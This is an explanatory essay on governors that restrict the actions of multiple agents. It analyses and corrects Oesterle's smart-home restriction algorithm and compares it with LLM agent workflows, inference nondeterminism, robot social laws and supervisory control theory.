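Under full control, the governor no longer has to predict how agents will respond to each other or which equilibrium they will settle into. As Oesterle points out, a game between many agents becomes a single optimisation problem, in which the governor looks for the best combination of actions and assigns each agent its part.

This is easy for the smart home, where 128 states and 216 combinations of the three agents' actions give a planner 27,648 cases, which a computer can examine almost instantly. But Oesterle's largest experiment has 20 agents with 10 actions each, which makes 10²⁰ joint actions. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. The number of agents matters more than the number of actions, because one more agent would multiply the total by 10, whereas giving all 20 agents an eleventh action would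 multiply it by less than 7.

These numbers show how large the search could be, but they don't prove that planning is hopeless. If the system's result were the sum of each agent's contribution, the planner could find the best action for each agent separately, in 20 × 10 = 200 checks. Planning becomes difficult when the value of an agent's action depends on what the others do and the planner doesn't know how.

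Leaving the agents some freedom does not reduce the number of possibilities either. An agent with 10 actions has 1,023 possible allowed sets, not counting the empty one, so 20 agents have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible restrictions, far more than their 10²⁰ joint actions. Partial control must therefore have some advantage other than a smaller search. A governor that has found only a mediocre restriction may still do well if the agents choose well within it, whereas a planner is stuck with the result of whatever combination it has found. Oesterle's experiments include large games in which full control earns nothing.

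### Fixed workflows and agents that choose their own steps

Developers face a similar choice when they build software around a language model. In a fixed workflow, they set the order of steps in advance and the model supplies the content of some steps. In an agent, the model chooses what to do next.

A workflow for refund requests might always look up the order, check whether the customer is eligible and draft a reply. Hydari and Iqbal describe a support agent that, given the same customer message each time, might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend passing the case to a person in a third.

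An agent can be modeled as a loop. Its state includes the user's goal, the conversation so far, any documents it has retrieved, its tools and the condition of its environment. The program uses this state to assemble a prompt, and the model writes a response. The program then converts the response into an action, carries it out and adds the result to the state. A slight difference in the response's wording can therefore lead to a different action, which returns different information and influences everything the model writes afterwards. A fixed workflow without branches interrupts this chain, because the next step is the same whatever the model wrote. But if the model first sorts messages into complaints and questions, and the program treats the two differently, the model's wording again determines what happens next.

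A workflow allows one action at each step only if we describe the actions coarsely. The model can still word the reply in many ways, and the order database may have changed since the last run. Developers can reduce the variation in wording by setting a seed, a number that makes the computer repeat the same "random" draws when the model picks its words. But Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot keep a webpage or a database entry from changing. To replay a run exactly, a developer would also have to save the text the model received and the results its tools returned.

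The workflow cannot adapt to a request that its developer did not anticipate. A customer who wants to correct a misspelt name on an old invoice always gets an eligibility check and a reply about refunds.

### Why identical settings can give different outputs

A language model may produce different outputs from the same input text. The model calculates a score for every possible next token, and the program running it usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the highest-scoring token, so the output should never vary.

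Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in 2025 that a language model's output can vary for the same input even when the model must always choose the most likely next token. One cause is rounding. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Computers keep many more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

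Companies that run language models process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change the last digits of the tokens' scores. If two tokens are almost tied, the change may affect which one is chosen. All later text builds on that token, so outputs for the same prompt can end up very different. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in models that write long chains of reasoning, where an early rounding difference can even affect the accuracy of the answer.

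The output can vary because the number of requests that arrive at the same time varies. The computation itself can be deterministic, but its starting state includes other people's traffic, which the user cannot see or control. A common earlier explanation was that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the laboratory's main reason for rejecting it, which is that the calculations usually contain no step in which that order matters.

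Engineers can remove this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size. When the laboratory described in *The Unseen Variable* ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, ordinary software produced 80 different outputs and the modified version produced one. Programs for running language models have begun to adopt the method, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the method slows SGLang, one such program, by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for the laboratory's original version. SGLang can also repeat outputs at temperatures above 0 if the user supplies a seed.

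Repeatable outputs make errors easier to investigate, because a developer can reproduce the run that went wrong, but they don't make errors less likely. A support agent that grants an unjustified refund will grant it again whenever it receives exactly the same input. A thousand identical runs also show no more than one about how the agent would respond to a differently worded request.

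## Forbidding as little as possible: the smart home algorithm

A governor that leaves agents some choice has to decide which of their actions to forbid. Suppose two agents share the smart home, and the window is open while the heating is off. The home has been in this state ten times before. Agent 1 turned on the heating five times, closed the window three times and did nothing twice. Agent 2 turned on the heating once, switched the lights six times and did nothing three times. If both keep these habits and choose independently, there is a 52% chance that the heating will be on with the window open after the next step.

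The governor can forbid one or both agents from adjusting the heating. The results below assume that an agent that loses an action divides its choices among its remaining actions in the same proportions as before.

| Who may not touch the heating | Degree of restriction | Chance of breaking the heating rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 52% |
| Agent 2 | 1/12 | 50% |
| Agent 1 | 1/12 | 4% |
| Both | 1/6 | 0% |

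Forbidding only agent 2 from using the heating is clearly a waste. The choice among the other three rows depends on how much risk the governor accepts and how much weight it gives to freedom.

### A limit on harm or a price on prohibitions

Oesterle poses the problem in two ways. One sets a limit α on the expected cost, which is the cost of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up:

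minimise r, subject to expected cost ≤ α

Here r is the degree of restriction. If the cost is 1 when the rule is broken and 0 when it is kept, the expected cost is the probability of breaking the rule. In the example, the governor restricts only agent 1 when α is 5%, but has to restrict both agents when α is 1%.

The other way puts a price on restriction, much like the slope of the line that Oesterle draws on his trade-off curve:

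maximise u − ω·r

where u is the value of the system objective and ω is the weight. In the example, the governor restricts both agents if ω is below 0.48, only agent 1 if ω is between 0.48 and 5.76, and nobody if it is higher.

A governor that chooses a limit α commits itself to restricting the agents as much as necessary to reach that limit, but no further. Restricting agent 1 is enough if α is 4%, but if α is 3.9%, the governor has to double the degree of restriction for a difference that nobody in the home would notice. Some limits are unattainable, for example when the heating is already on beside an open window and the governor may not forbid inaction.

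The limit applies to each step separately, so even a small α can allow a lot of harm over time. If the chance of breaking the rule is 1% in each step and the steps are independent, the chance of breaking it at least once in 100 steps is 63%. A certain loss of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 also have the same expected cost. If a governor should put more weight on avoiding disasters than nuisances, the costs have to reflect that, because α only limits the expected cost.

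Choosing ω sets the same threshold for every prohibition. With two agents and six actions each, one prohibition adds 1/12 to the degree of restriction, so at ω = 1 it must lower the chance of breaking the rule by at least 8.3 percentage points. Restricting agent 1 easily meets this threshold, but then restricting agent 2 as well does not, because only 4 points are left to gain. In a home with 20 agents, one prohibition adds only 1/120 and has to lower the chance by less than one point, so the governor becomes stricter even though ω is unchanged. Rescaling the objective also requires a new ω. If breaking the rule counts as 10 instead of 1, ω must be ten times as high to give the same decisions.

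The two formulations can also lead to different restrictions whatever numbers the governor picks. Suppose restricting agent 1 alone lowered the chance of breaking the rule only to 30%. A governor with α at 30% would choose this compromise, but no weight would lead to it, because a weight below 3.12 favors restricting both agents and a weight above 3.12 favors restricting nobody.

For the smart home, Oesterle uses the limit. He tried the weight in a later experiment, where the governor learns by trial and error.

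### Count, estimate, remove

The governor needs information about the rule and how the home responds to each combination of actions, but not about the agents' goals. At each step, it does the following.

1. It looks up how often each agent has chosen each action in the current state. With three agents, 128 states and six actions, the table has 2,304 counters.
2. It turns the counts into probabilities. An agent that chose the heating in five out of ten cases gets 50% for the heating. If the governor has never seen the state, it gives all actions the same probability.
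3. It multiplies the agents' probabilities to get the probability of each combination, then multiplies this by the cost of the state that the combination would lead to.
4. It adds up these expected costs. If the total is at most α, it stops and announces the allowed actions.
5. Otherwise it adds up, for each action of each agent, the expected cost of all combinations that contain the action. It forbids the action with the highest sum, deletes those combinations and returns to step 4. It may never forbid doing nothing.

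After the agents have chosen, the governor adds their choices to the counters. The 2021 version of the algorithm gives a violation a cost of 1. The thesis multiplies by a utility of −1 in the same place, which works only if the sign is reversed.

For the two agents above, the third step gives these probabilities. The combinations in bold break the heating rule.

| | Agent 2: heating (10%) | Agent 2: lights (60%) | Agent 2: nothing (30%) |
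|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: heating (50%)** | **5%** | **30%** | **15%** |
| **Agent 1: window (30%)** | 3% | 18% | 9% |
| **Agent 1: nothing (20%)** | **2%** | 12% | 6% |

The bold cells add up to 52%. Suppose α is 5%. Agent 1's heating has the highest sum, 50%, followed by agent 2's lights with 30% and agent 2's heating with 7%. The governor forbids agent 1 to turn on the heating, which deletes the top row. The remaining 2% is below α, so the governor stops. Agent 2 may still turn on the heating, because it rarely does so.

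The lights get a much higher sum than agent 2's heating, although they have nothing to do with the rule. Agent 2 often happens to switch the lights while agent 1 turns on the heating, and the algorithm adds the whole cost of a combination to the sum of every action in it. This causes no problem here because agent 1's heating comes first, but it does in other cases.

### What the experiment found

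Oesterle tested the algorithm on homes with two, three and five agents. The agents followed random policies, which gave either one fixed action or probabilities over actions for every state. Each simulation started in a random state and ran for 100 steps, with and without the governor, and he averaged the results of ten runs.

Ungoverned homes broke the heating rule about a quarter of the time, and the governor reduced this substantially in all six settings. Both the cost and the degree of restriction fell during the simulation, which Oesterle takes as evidence that the governor learned to predict the agents and could therefore forbid less. The benefit tended to shrink with more agents.

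He shows the results as curves without a table of values, so they can only be read roughly. The scale for the degree of restriction has marks up to 20% in both versions, so the governor probably never forbade much more than a fifth of the actions on average. The scale for relative improvement has marks up to 100% for agents with fixed actions and up to 80% for the others, which suggests that the governor did better against the more predictable agents. The results also come from only ten runs. If each point on a curve averages ten homes at one step, a true rate of 25% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

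The restriction falls as the governor learns to predict the agents. Suppose three agents are in a state the governor has never seen, with the window open and the heating off. The algorithm gives every action the same probability, so it forbids all three agents from using the heating, a degree of restriction of 1/6. If the agents' actions are fixed, one visit to the state lets the governor predict their next combination with apparent certainty. If that combination is harmless, the governor forbids nothing the next time. If it is harmful, one prohibition brings the calculated cost to zero, and the degree falls to 1/18.

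The comparison between different numbers of agents is harder to interpret, because Oesterle also changed α. He set it to 1.5/6ⁿ for n agents, which is about 4.2% for two agents, 0.7% for three and 0.02% for five. The limit was therefore more than 200 times as strict for five agents as for two. Oesterle conjectures that the governor helped less with five agents because the probabilities were spread over more combinations, so no single combination stood out as dangerous.

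The agents in these simulations also had no goals and followed random policies. Using such agents shows that the algorithm doesn't depend on consistent preferences, which was one of Oesterle's aims. But he developed the method for agents that act strategically, and an agent with a random policy will never look for a way around a prohibition. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how well the algorithm would work on agents with goals.

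### How the work grows with the number of agents

With n agents and k actions each, the worst-case running time grows in proportion to n²·kⁿ⁺². The table of combinations has kⁿ entries, the governor may have to forbid almost n·k actions, and before each prohibition it has to search the table once for every remaining action. The estimates below are for k = 6 and a computer that performs a billion operations per second.

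| Agents | Combinations of actions | Operations per step, roughly | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 5,000 | 5 microseconds |
| 3 | 216 | 70,000 | 70 microseconds |
| 5 | 7,776 | 7 million | 7 milliseconds |
| 10 | 60 million | 220 billion | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 1,700 years |

The algorithm can easily handle five agents, but with ten it is too slow for a light switch that should respond at once, and it cannot handle twenty. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, since the formula leaves out constant factors.

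The heating rule does not require the full table. Agent i flips the window with probability wᵢ and the heating with probability hᵢ. If the window is open and the heating off, a violation occurs when somebody flips the heating and nobody flips the window. Its probability is the product of all (1 − wᵢ) minus the product of all (1 − wᵢ − hᵢ). For the two agents above, this is 0.7 − 0.18 = 0.52, as before, and for twenty agents it takes about forty multiplications. The exponential running time therefore comes from using a method that works for any rule, including rules without such a pattern. Oesterle leaves a more efficient representation of the governor's knowledge to later work.

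The number of variables causes a separate problem, because each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of states. A home with 30 of them has more than a billion states. A sparse table, which stores only the states that have occurred, would save memory, but most states the governor encounters would still be new to it. It also cannot apply what it has learned from similar states. For example, it cannot use at night what it learned about an open window during the day.

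On a poster for the 2021 paper, Pernpeintner adds that the method needs a fixed set of agents, because the governor keeps separate counts for each one and cannot generalise to a newcomer. The method therefore doesn't suit a marketplace that traders enter and leave. The governor also calculates its prohibitions from scratch at every step, so an action may be allowed at one step, forbidden at the next and then allowed again.

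### Prohibitions that achieve nothing

Pernpeintner stated a theorem about the algorithm in 2021 without proof, and the thesis proves it. According to the theorem, if the calculated cost of everyone doing nothing is at most α, the algorithm always brings the total down to α or less with the least restriction, meaning that no larger set of allowed actions would also do so. Oesterle also concludes that the probability of breaking the rule in the next step is at most α.

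The total does fall to α, because the algorithm doesn't stop until it has. The other two claims fail in small cases. Oesterle's thesis repeats both, and no later correction seems to have appeared. The calculations in the rest of this section are new.

Suppose the window is open, the heating is off and each violation costs 20 euros. Agent 1 can do nothing or flip the blinds, and it flips them five times out of nine. Agent 2 can do nothing, turn on the heating at the wall or turn it on from a phone, and it uses each heating control 45% of the time. The governor accepts an expected cost of 1 euro.

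| | Agent 2: nothing | Agent 2: wall control | Agent 2: phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: nothing** | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Agent 1: blinds** | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The blinds have a sum of 10 euros and each heating control has 9, so the algorithm forbids the blinds first, which leaves 8 euros. It then forbids one heating control, which leaves 4, and the other, which leaves 0. Doing nothing is now the only action open to either agent. But the blinds never caused harm, and once agent 2 has lost both heating controls, agent 1 could flip the blinds at no cost. The algorithm produces a degree of restriction of 7/12, when 1/3 would have been enough.

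The proof is wrong because it compares costs from different moments. It relies on the claim that an action the algorithm removed early must have been at least as costly as the one it removed last, so putting it back would push the total above α again. But the blinds, which cost 10 euros when the algorithm removed them, cost nothing by the end because they can no longer form a harmful combination with the actions that remain.

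The same thing can happen in the smart home with Oesterle's own settings. Suppose there are three agents in a state that the governor has never seen, with the window closed and the heating off. The rule is broken only if somebody opens the window and somebody turns on the heating in the same step. Three prohibitions would be enough to prevent this, by forbidding the window to every agent. The algorithm always uses four, because once it has forbidden the window or the heating to one agent, that agent's other control has the highest sum. The other two prohibitions depend on how the program breaks ties. It may forbid both controls to a second agent, in which case each of the four prohibitions is needed as long as the others stand. It may instead forbid the window to the two remaining agents, which makes the heating prohibition on the first agent pointless.

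After the algorithm finishes, the governor can remove unnecessary restrictions by going through the forbidden actions one at a time and allowing each again if the total stays at or below α. One pass is enough, because allowing more actions can never lower the total as the algorithm calculates it. In the example with the blinds, the governor would allow the blinds again and keep both heating controls forbidden.

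The repaired algorithm would find a least restriction, but not always the one with the fewest prohibitions. For example, forbidding both controls to two agents is a least restriction because dropping any of the four prohibitions would make a violation possible. But forbidding the window to all three agents takes only three prohibitions. To find the smallest number, a governor has to compare different combinations of prohibitions, and that search grows very quickly.

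### Why the limit may not hold

The claim that α limits the chance of harm fails for a different reason. When the algorithm forbids an action, it deletes that action's probability from the table. But the agent still has to act, so the deleted probability moves to the remaining actions.

Suppose a single agent does nothing 10% of the time, takes action a 50% of the time and takes action b 40% of the time. Both a and b are harmful, and the limit α is 40%. The calculated risk is 90%, so the algorithm forbids a. The table now shows a risk of 40%, which is within the limit, so the algorithm stops. But Oesterle assumes that the relative probabilities of the remaining actions stay the same, so b remains four times as likely as doing nothing, and the agent now chooses it 80% of the time. Forbidding one of the two harmful actions has lowered the actual risk only from 90% to 80%, which is twice the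 limit.

In the first example of this section, after the governor had forbidden agent 1 to use the heating, the table showed a 2% chance of breaking the rule, but the actual chance was 4%. This made no difference with α at 5%, but with α at 3% the algorithm would have stopped too early.

Oesterle's settings can produce a larger gap. If three agents are in an unfamiliar state with the window open and the heating on, the algorithm allows each of them only to operate the window, operate the heating or do nothing. It calculates a risk of 1/216, which is within the limit of 1/144. But if each agent is equally likely to choose any of these three actions, the chance that all of them do nothing and the violation continues is 1/27, more than five times the limit. No other restriction does better under the same assumption, because the governor is not allowed to forbid doing nothing, so the limit cannot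 be met even though the algorithm calculates that it has been.

The obvious correction is to divide the remaining harmful probability by the total remaining probability. In the example with a and b, this gives 0.4/0.5 = 80%, so the governor would also forbid b. The restoring pass then needs more care, because allowing a harmless action can now lower the risk by drawing some of the agent's choices away from harmful ones.

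Dividing does not work when no probability remains. Suppose three agents with fixed actions have been in the current state once before, when agent 1 turned on the heating, agent 2 switched the lights and agent 3 flipped the blinds. The governor gives each of these actions a probability of 100%, so all three have the same sum. If it breaks the tie by forbidding agent 3 to flip the blinds, the calculated risk drops to zero, because the governor has no record of agent 3 doing anything else in this state. But agent 1 still turns on the heating. The governor could avoid this by starting every counter at one instead of zero, so that no action has a probability of zero.

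The counters also count a choice the same way whether the agent made it freely or because the governor had forbidden something else. An example is a single agent that turns on the heating whenever it can and otherwise does nothing, with α at 5%.

- On the first visit to the state, the governor knows nothing and forbids the heating. The agent does nothing.
- On the second visit, the record contains only inaction, so the governor allows everything. The agent turns on the heating.
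- On the next 18 visits, the governor forbids the heating, and the agent does nothing each time.
- On the visit after that, the heating makes up only one in twenty recorded choices. The governor lifts the ban, and the agent turns on the heating again.

In the long run, this agent breaks the rule on about 5% of visits, so α holds on average but not for a single visit, where a violation is either impossible or certain. The example also shows that a falling degree of restriction doesn't by itself prove learning, because a governor can become more lenient by forgetting what made it strict. In Oesterle's experiment the cost fell too, which is better evidence of learning.

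Multiplying the agents' probabilities gives a wrong estimate when the agents respond to the same event. Suppose the window is closed and the heating is off. Agent 1 opens the window half the time, and agent 2 turns on the heating half the time. The algorithm calculates a 25% chance that both happen. If both agents act whenever somebody comes home, the true chance is 50%. If agent 1 acts on warm evenings and agent 2 on cold ones, it is 0%. The governor could detect these patterns by counting combinations of actions instead of individual actions, but it would need far more observations.

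The assumption that agents keep the same proportions is probably the weakest part of the method. It suits the random agents of the experiment, but an agent that wants a warm room will switch to the phone when it loses the wall control, even if it has never used the phone before. The algorithm would give the phone a probability of zero until the first violation. Oesterle and colleagues wrote in 2022 that agents "can (and probably will)" adapt to the restrictions they face, and they replaced the counters with reinforcement learning, which doesn't require fixed proportions or independent choices but has no comparable theorem about forbidding as little as possible.

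## Least restrictive rules in robotics and control engineering

Roboticists and control engineers asked how little a governor can forbid long before Oesterle did, and they have proved some of their answers. They usually assume more than he does, namely that the designer knows which states the system can reach, and often what the agents want, and so can work out the rules in advance. The smart home governor has to learn about its agents while they act.

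### Traffic laws for robots

Around 1990, researchers at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by individual members of the department. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) use the project to show the problems with the two obvious ways of preventing collisions. A single programmer could hardly control all the robots, and would have to reprogram them whenever somebody added one. But if everyone programs freely and the robots settle conflicts when they meet, the robots may have to negotiate at every step.

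Their alternative is a social law, a set of rules that a designer fixes before the robots start and that every programmer can count on the others to obey. For example, if all robots keep to the right of a path, they avoid head-on collisions without communicating.

A ban on all movement would prevent collisions but also stop agents from reaching their goals, so Shoham and Tennenholtz require a law to be useful. They mark some states as possible goals. A law is useful if every agent can get from any of these states to any other by a lawful plan that is certain to work, whatever lawful actions the other agents take. Tightening a law helps an agent plan by making the others more predictable, but it also removes actions that the plan may need.

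One example is a square grid with n stations on each side. A robot can move to a neighbouring station or stay where it is, and two robots at the same station have collided. If the robots can't sense each other, one useful law sends them all around a single closed route, up the right-hand column and then back and forth along the rows until they return to the bottom. They all move at the same speed, so none catches up with another. This is full control, because the law allows only one action at each station, but it makes travel slow. On a 10 × 10 grid, a robot needs 99 steps to reach the station just behind it.

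Blind robots can have more freedom than the closed route allows. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, describe a law under which robots start on the border, travel down the left-hand column and along the bottom row, and then move from the lower right corner to the upper left. At most stations on this last stretch, they may move either up or left. Either move brings a robot exactly one step closer to the upper left corner, so two robots could meet only if they had already been in the same place. A lap takes 36 steps on the 10 × 10 grid, compared with 100 on the closed route, and on each lap a robot can pass through any station it chooses.

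For robots that can see the neighbouring stations, Shoham and Tennenholtz designed rules closer to those of city traffic. One-way streets in alternating directions divide the grid into blocks. The first robot to reach a junction has priority, and inside a block the robots follow a prescribed pattern that still lets them visit every station. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n, so a trip of length n takes up to three times as long. Most of the delay is a required wait inside the block. Robots can switch off their engines during this wait, so long trips use hardly any extra energy.

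The wait is needed because moving off after a stop takes longer than an ordinary step. If it takes only 1.5 times as long, the designer can drop the wait, and trips take about 1.5t. How much a law has to forbid therefore depends partly on the hardware, and Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that robots which accelerate quickly may be worth more than a sophisticated communication system.

### How hard it is to find a useful law

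A person can invent traffic laws for a grid, but Shoham and Tennenholtz also wanted a computer to find a useful law from a description of the agents' states, actions and goals. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every large case.

Prohibitions are hard to choose because they interact. Suppose an agent has to pass a series of gates, each of which opens to any of three keys. Every key has an opposite and works only if the law forbids that opposite. Banning one key to get through the first gate may therefore make the tenth impossible to open. With 30 pairs of keys, there are more than a billion ways to choose which key of each pair to ban, and the designer may have to try a large share of them.

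Finding a law is easier when a robot's state consists of a few separate parts, such as its position, its orientation and the position of its arm, and only a few rules affect each part. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that the time needed then grows only moderately with the number of states. They also point out that a designer has to find the law only once, before the robots start, so a long computation may be acceptable. This reasoning does not apply to the smart home algorithm, which calculates new prohibitions at every step.

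### Minimal laws and simple laws

The same system may have many useful laws. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a useful law minimal if no other useful law forbids only some of what it forbids.

The standard for a minimal law is slightly more demanding than that for a least restriction, from which the governor can't drop any single prohibition. Suppose two robots must report to their base by radio. The new radio always works, but it interferes with the old one, so a robot can rely on the old radio only if the other robot uses the old one too. The law bans both robots from using the new radio. If the governor lifted the ban for only one robot, the other could no longer count on getting through, but if it lifted the ban for both, both could use the new radio. The law is therefore a least restriction but not a minimal law, and a governor that tested the prohibitions one at a time would not discover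 that it could drop both.

After the change, the old radio is no longer reliable. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz note that relaxing a law can spoil plans that used to work, and they define a variant of minimality under which a relaxation is an improvement only if those plans still work. Under that definition, the ban on the new radio could stay.

Their main example is a circular track on which vehicles can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay where they are. Making everyone move clockwise all the time is useful but not minimal. If the vehicles can see two stations in each direction, two prohibitions are enough:

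- A vehicle may not stay where it is if another vehicle is directly behind it, on its anticlockwise side.
- A vehicle may not move anticlockwise unless the next two stations on that side are free.

Moving clockwise is then always allowed and always safe, because a vehicle directly ahead has to move on and a vehicle two stations ahead is not allowed to come back. Suppose two vehicles share a track with ten stations, and each is equally likely to find the other at any of the remaining nine. The average degree of restriction is 2/3 if both must move clockwise and only 1/9 under the minimal law.

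In general, even deciding whether a designer can lift one prohibition is NP-hard. The designer has to know whether every agent would still have a plan that works whatever the others could then do. This check was easy in the smart home only because the algorithm there looks just one step ahead. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give a fast method for agents that each start with a fixed plan. It traces every state that agent 2 could reach while agent 1 carries out its plan, and forbids agent 2 only those actions that would disrupt agent 1's plan. It then does the same with the roles reversed.

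A practical weakness of the minimal law for the track is that vehicles must detect one another. A vehicle that fails to notice another behind it may stay where it is and cause a crash, whereas a vehicle can keep moving clockwise without detecting anything. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore add simplicity as a criterion: a designer simplifies a law by merging situations so that agents have fewer to tell apart. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz compare this to overtaking on a country road. Drivers may normally overtake if nothing is coming, but at night, with unreliable headlamps, a complete ban would probably be better.

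On the circular track, no law is both minimal and simple. A designer can simplify any law that distinguishes between situations by replacing it with "always move clockwise", but that rule isn't minimal, since a vehicle with nobody nearby could safely stay where it is. The two criteria conflict here because staying still is safe only for a vehicle that can see. On the grid, however, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that the looser law for blind robots is both minimal and simple, because a robot needs to know only its own position to use the freedom it has.

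### Two robots and one corridor

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz mention that a system may have several minimal laws and that choosing among them may require an outside criterion. For example, two robots stand at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for one, and both must decide at the same moment whether to enter or wait. Forbidding robot 1 to enter prevents a collision, and so does forbidding robot 2. Both rules are least restrictions, and each has a degree of restriction of 1/4 because it removes one of the four actions the robots have between them.

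If both robots need to cross, a permanent ban on either isn't useful in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense. The governor could instead let them take turns, so that in any given minute one robot may enter and the other may not. Suppose a robot that enters at the start of a minute leaves before the minute ends. An even split gives each robot every other minute, but the governor could also give robot 1 nine minutes out of ten. Robot 2 would still be sure to cross eventually, every prohibition would still be necessary, and the degree of restriction would still be 1/4 in every minute. Both timetables are therefore minimal, although robot 2 gets five times as many turns under the even split.

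Choosing between several minimal laws doesn't always raise a question of fairness. On the circular track, swapping clockwise and anticlockwise produces another minimal law, and the choice between the two matters about as much as which side of the road a country drives on. The choice does raise a question of fairness in the corridor, where every prohibition that helps one robot hurts the other. The governor can't choose between timetables by counting prohibitions, so it needs other information, such as whose delivery is urgent or who waited last time. If it has none, it can alternate or draw lots.

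An unfair timetable may also be hard to maintain. Tennenholtz (1998) notes that the theory of social laws assumes agents obey, and that some laws may be irrational to follow if each agent has a different designer. The owner of a robot allotted one minute in ten has a motive to program it to cheat.

### Supervisors that can forbid only some events

Control engineers started with factories, where a supervisor can't prevent everything that goes wrong. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham survey the theory that they and others developed in the 1980s. The theory separates controllable events, which a supervisor can prevent, from uncontrollable ones. The supervisor tracks the sequence of events so far and selects which controllable events to disable next, but it never forces an event to happen.

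One of their examples is a machine that is always idle, working or down. Its state changes when it starts, finishes, breaks down or returns to service after a repair. Suppose the supervisor can prevent a start or a repair, but can't prevent a breakdown or stop a working machine from finishing. Suppose also that the machine drops each finished part into a tray that holds one, that a worker empties the tray now and then, and that the machine must never finish a part while the tray is full.

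The supervisor can't disable the finish event, so it has to prevent the machine from starting while the tray is full. This rules out some harmless sequences of events in which the worker would have emptied the tray before the machine finished, but the supervisor can't rely on that. It can allow everything else, including repairs at any time.

No other supervisor that keeps the rule can permit more than this. Ramadge and Wonham prove that such a most permissive supervisor exists in general if it sees every event and events happen one at a time. They call a set of permitted histories controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. Suppose two supervisors both forbid the machine to start while the tray is full. One also forbids all repairs, and the other also forbids the machine to start again once it has finished its first part. A third supervisor could permit every history that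 at least one of them permits. Each of these histories is safe, and if an uncontrollable event follows, the supervisor that permitted the history also permits the result. The combined set is therefore controllable too. Combining all acceptable supervisors in this way gives the largest acceptable set, which contains every history that any of them permits.

Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, look for the richest behaviour that satisfies the specification. They do so because a supervisor that disabled every controllable event would often satisfy it, but only trivially. The time a computer needs to find this behaviour grows moderately with the number of states. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, and ten machines with five states each can be in almost 10 million combined states.

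The corridor is much easier for such a supervisor. As long as the robots enter one at a time, it can leave both ends open until one robot goes in, then close the other end. There is a single most permissive solution, and nobody has to decide in advance which robot goes first. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The two must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to where they started. At first, either may leave its room. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze.

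This doesn't remove the question of fairness, because the faster robot now always gets the corridor. "Most permissive" describes the system as a whole and guarantees very little to any one agent. The mouse, for example, may wait forever, because the cat can go home at any time but the supervisor can't make it do so. That satisfies Ramadge and Wonham's requirement, which is only that a return remains possible. It would fail Shoham and Tennenholtz's test if the mouse needed to reach another room, since no plan could guarantee that the mouse would get there.

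### When no supervisor is the most permissive

Ramadge and Wonham warn that a single best solution may not exist if events can happen simultaneously or messages arrive late. In the corridor, both robots might enter at the same instant, so the supervisor has to close one end beforehand and must again choose which robot to keep out. It could avoid this choice if it could forbid only the combination of both robots entering. Su defines a form of control for systems whose components act at the same time, and shows that a largest permitted behaviour exists under that definition. But Oesterle's governor restricts each agent separately, before they all choose at once, so it can't forbid only the combination and would also have to choose which robot to keep out.

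The same thing happens when the supervisor can't observe everything. Suppose the robots enter one at a time and each needs to cross once. The supervisor controls a light at each end but can detect only robot 2. It can keep robot 1's light red and let robot 2 through. Or it can let robot 1 through, but then it has to keep robot 2 out because it can't detect whether robot 1 has entered. It can't combine the two policies, because robot 2's light would have to be green if robot 1 is still waiting and red if it isn't, and the supervisor can't distinguish the two cases.

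Wonham and colleagues add that looking for a solution that cannot be improved is little help here, since a designer usually has no idea where to find one. Engineers therefore often settle for a more cautious supervisor, which disables only events it can observe. Among supervisors of this type there is again a single most permissive one, although it may permit nothing even where a less cautious supervisor would permit something.

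In the corridor, the cautious supervisor always lets robot 1 through because it can't disable an entry that it can't detect. It therefore keeps out robot 2, whose entry it can detect. I doubt anyone would choose this result on purpose, and it comes entirely from a technical condition that makes the solution unique.

Ramadge and Wonham use an example of two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections to show how missing information can make a supervisor more restrictive. The vehicles must never occupy the same section. The supervisor can't detect one of the moves between sections, so it makes the second vehicle wait at the station until the first has reached the last section, even though the rule would allow the second vehicle to follow much more closely.

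Several supervisors can also conflict with each other. If a different supervisor controls each end of the corridor and each makes its own robot wait for the other to go first, neither robot will ever move. Neither supervisor causes a deadlock alone, so a designer can discover the problem only by examining them together.

### Shields for learning agents

A program that learns by trial and error has to try actions before it knows what they do, and some may be dangerous. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed putting a "shield" between such a program and its surroundings. The designer supplies a safety rule and a rough model of how the surroundings respond, and a computer uses them to work out which actions could lead to a violation. These include actions that are harmless in themselves but leave no safe way to continue.

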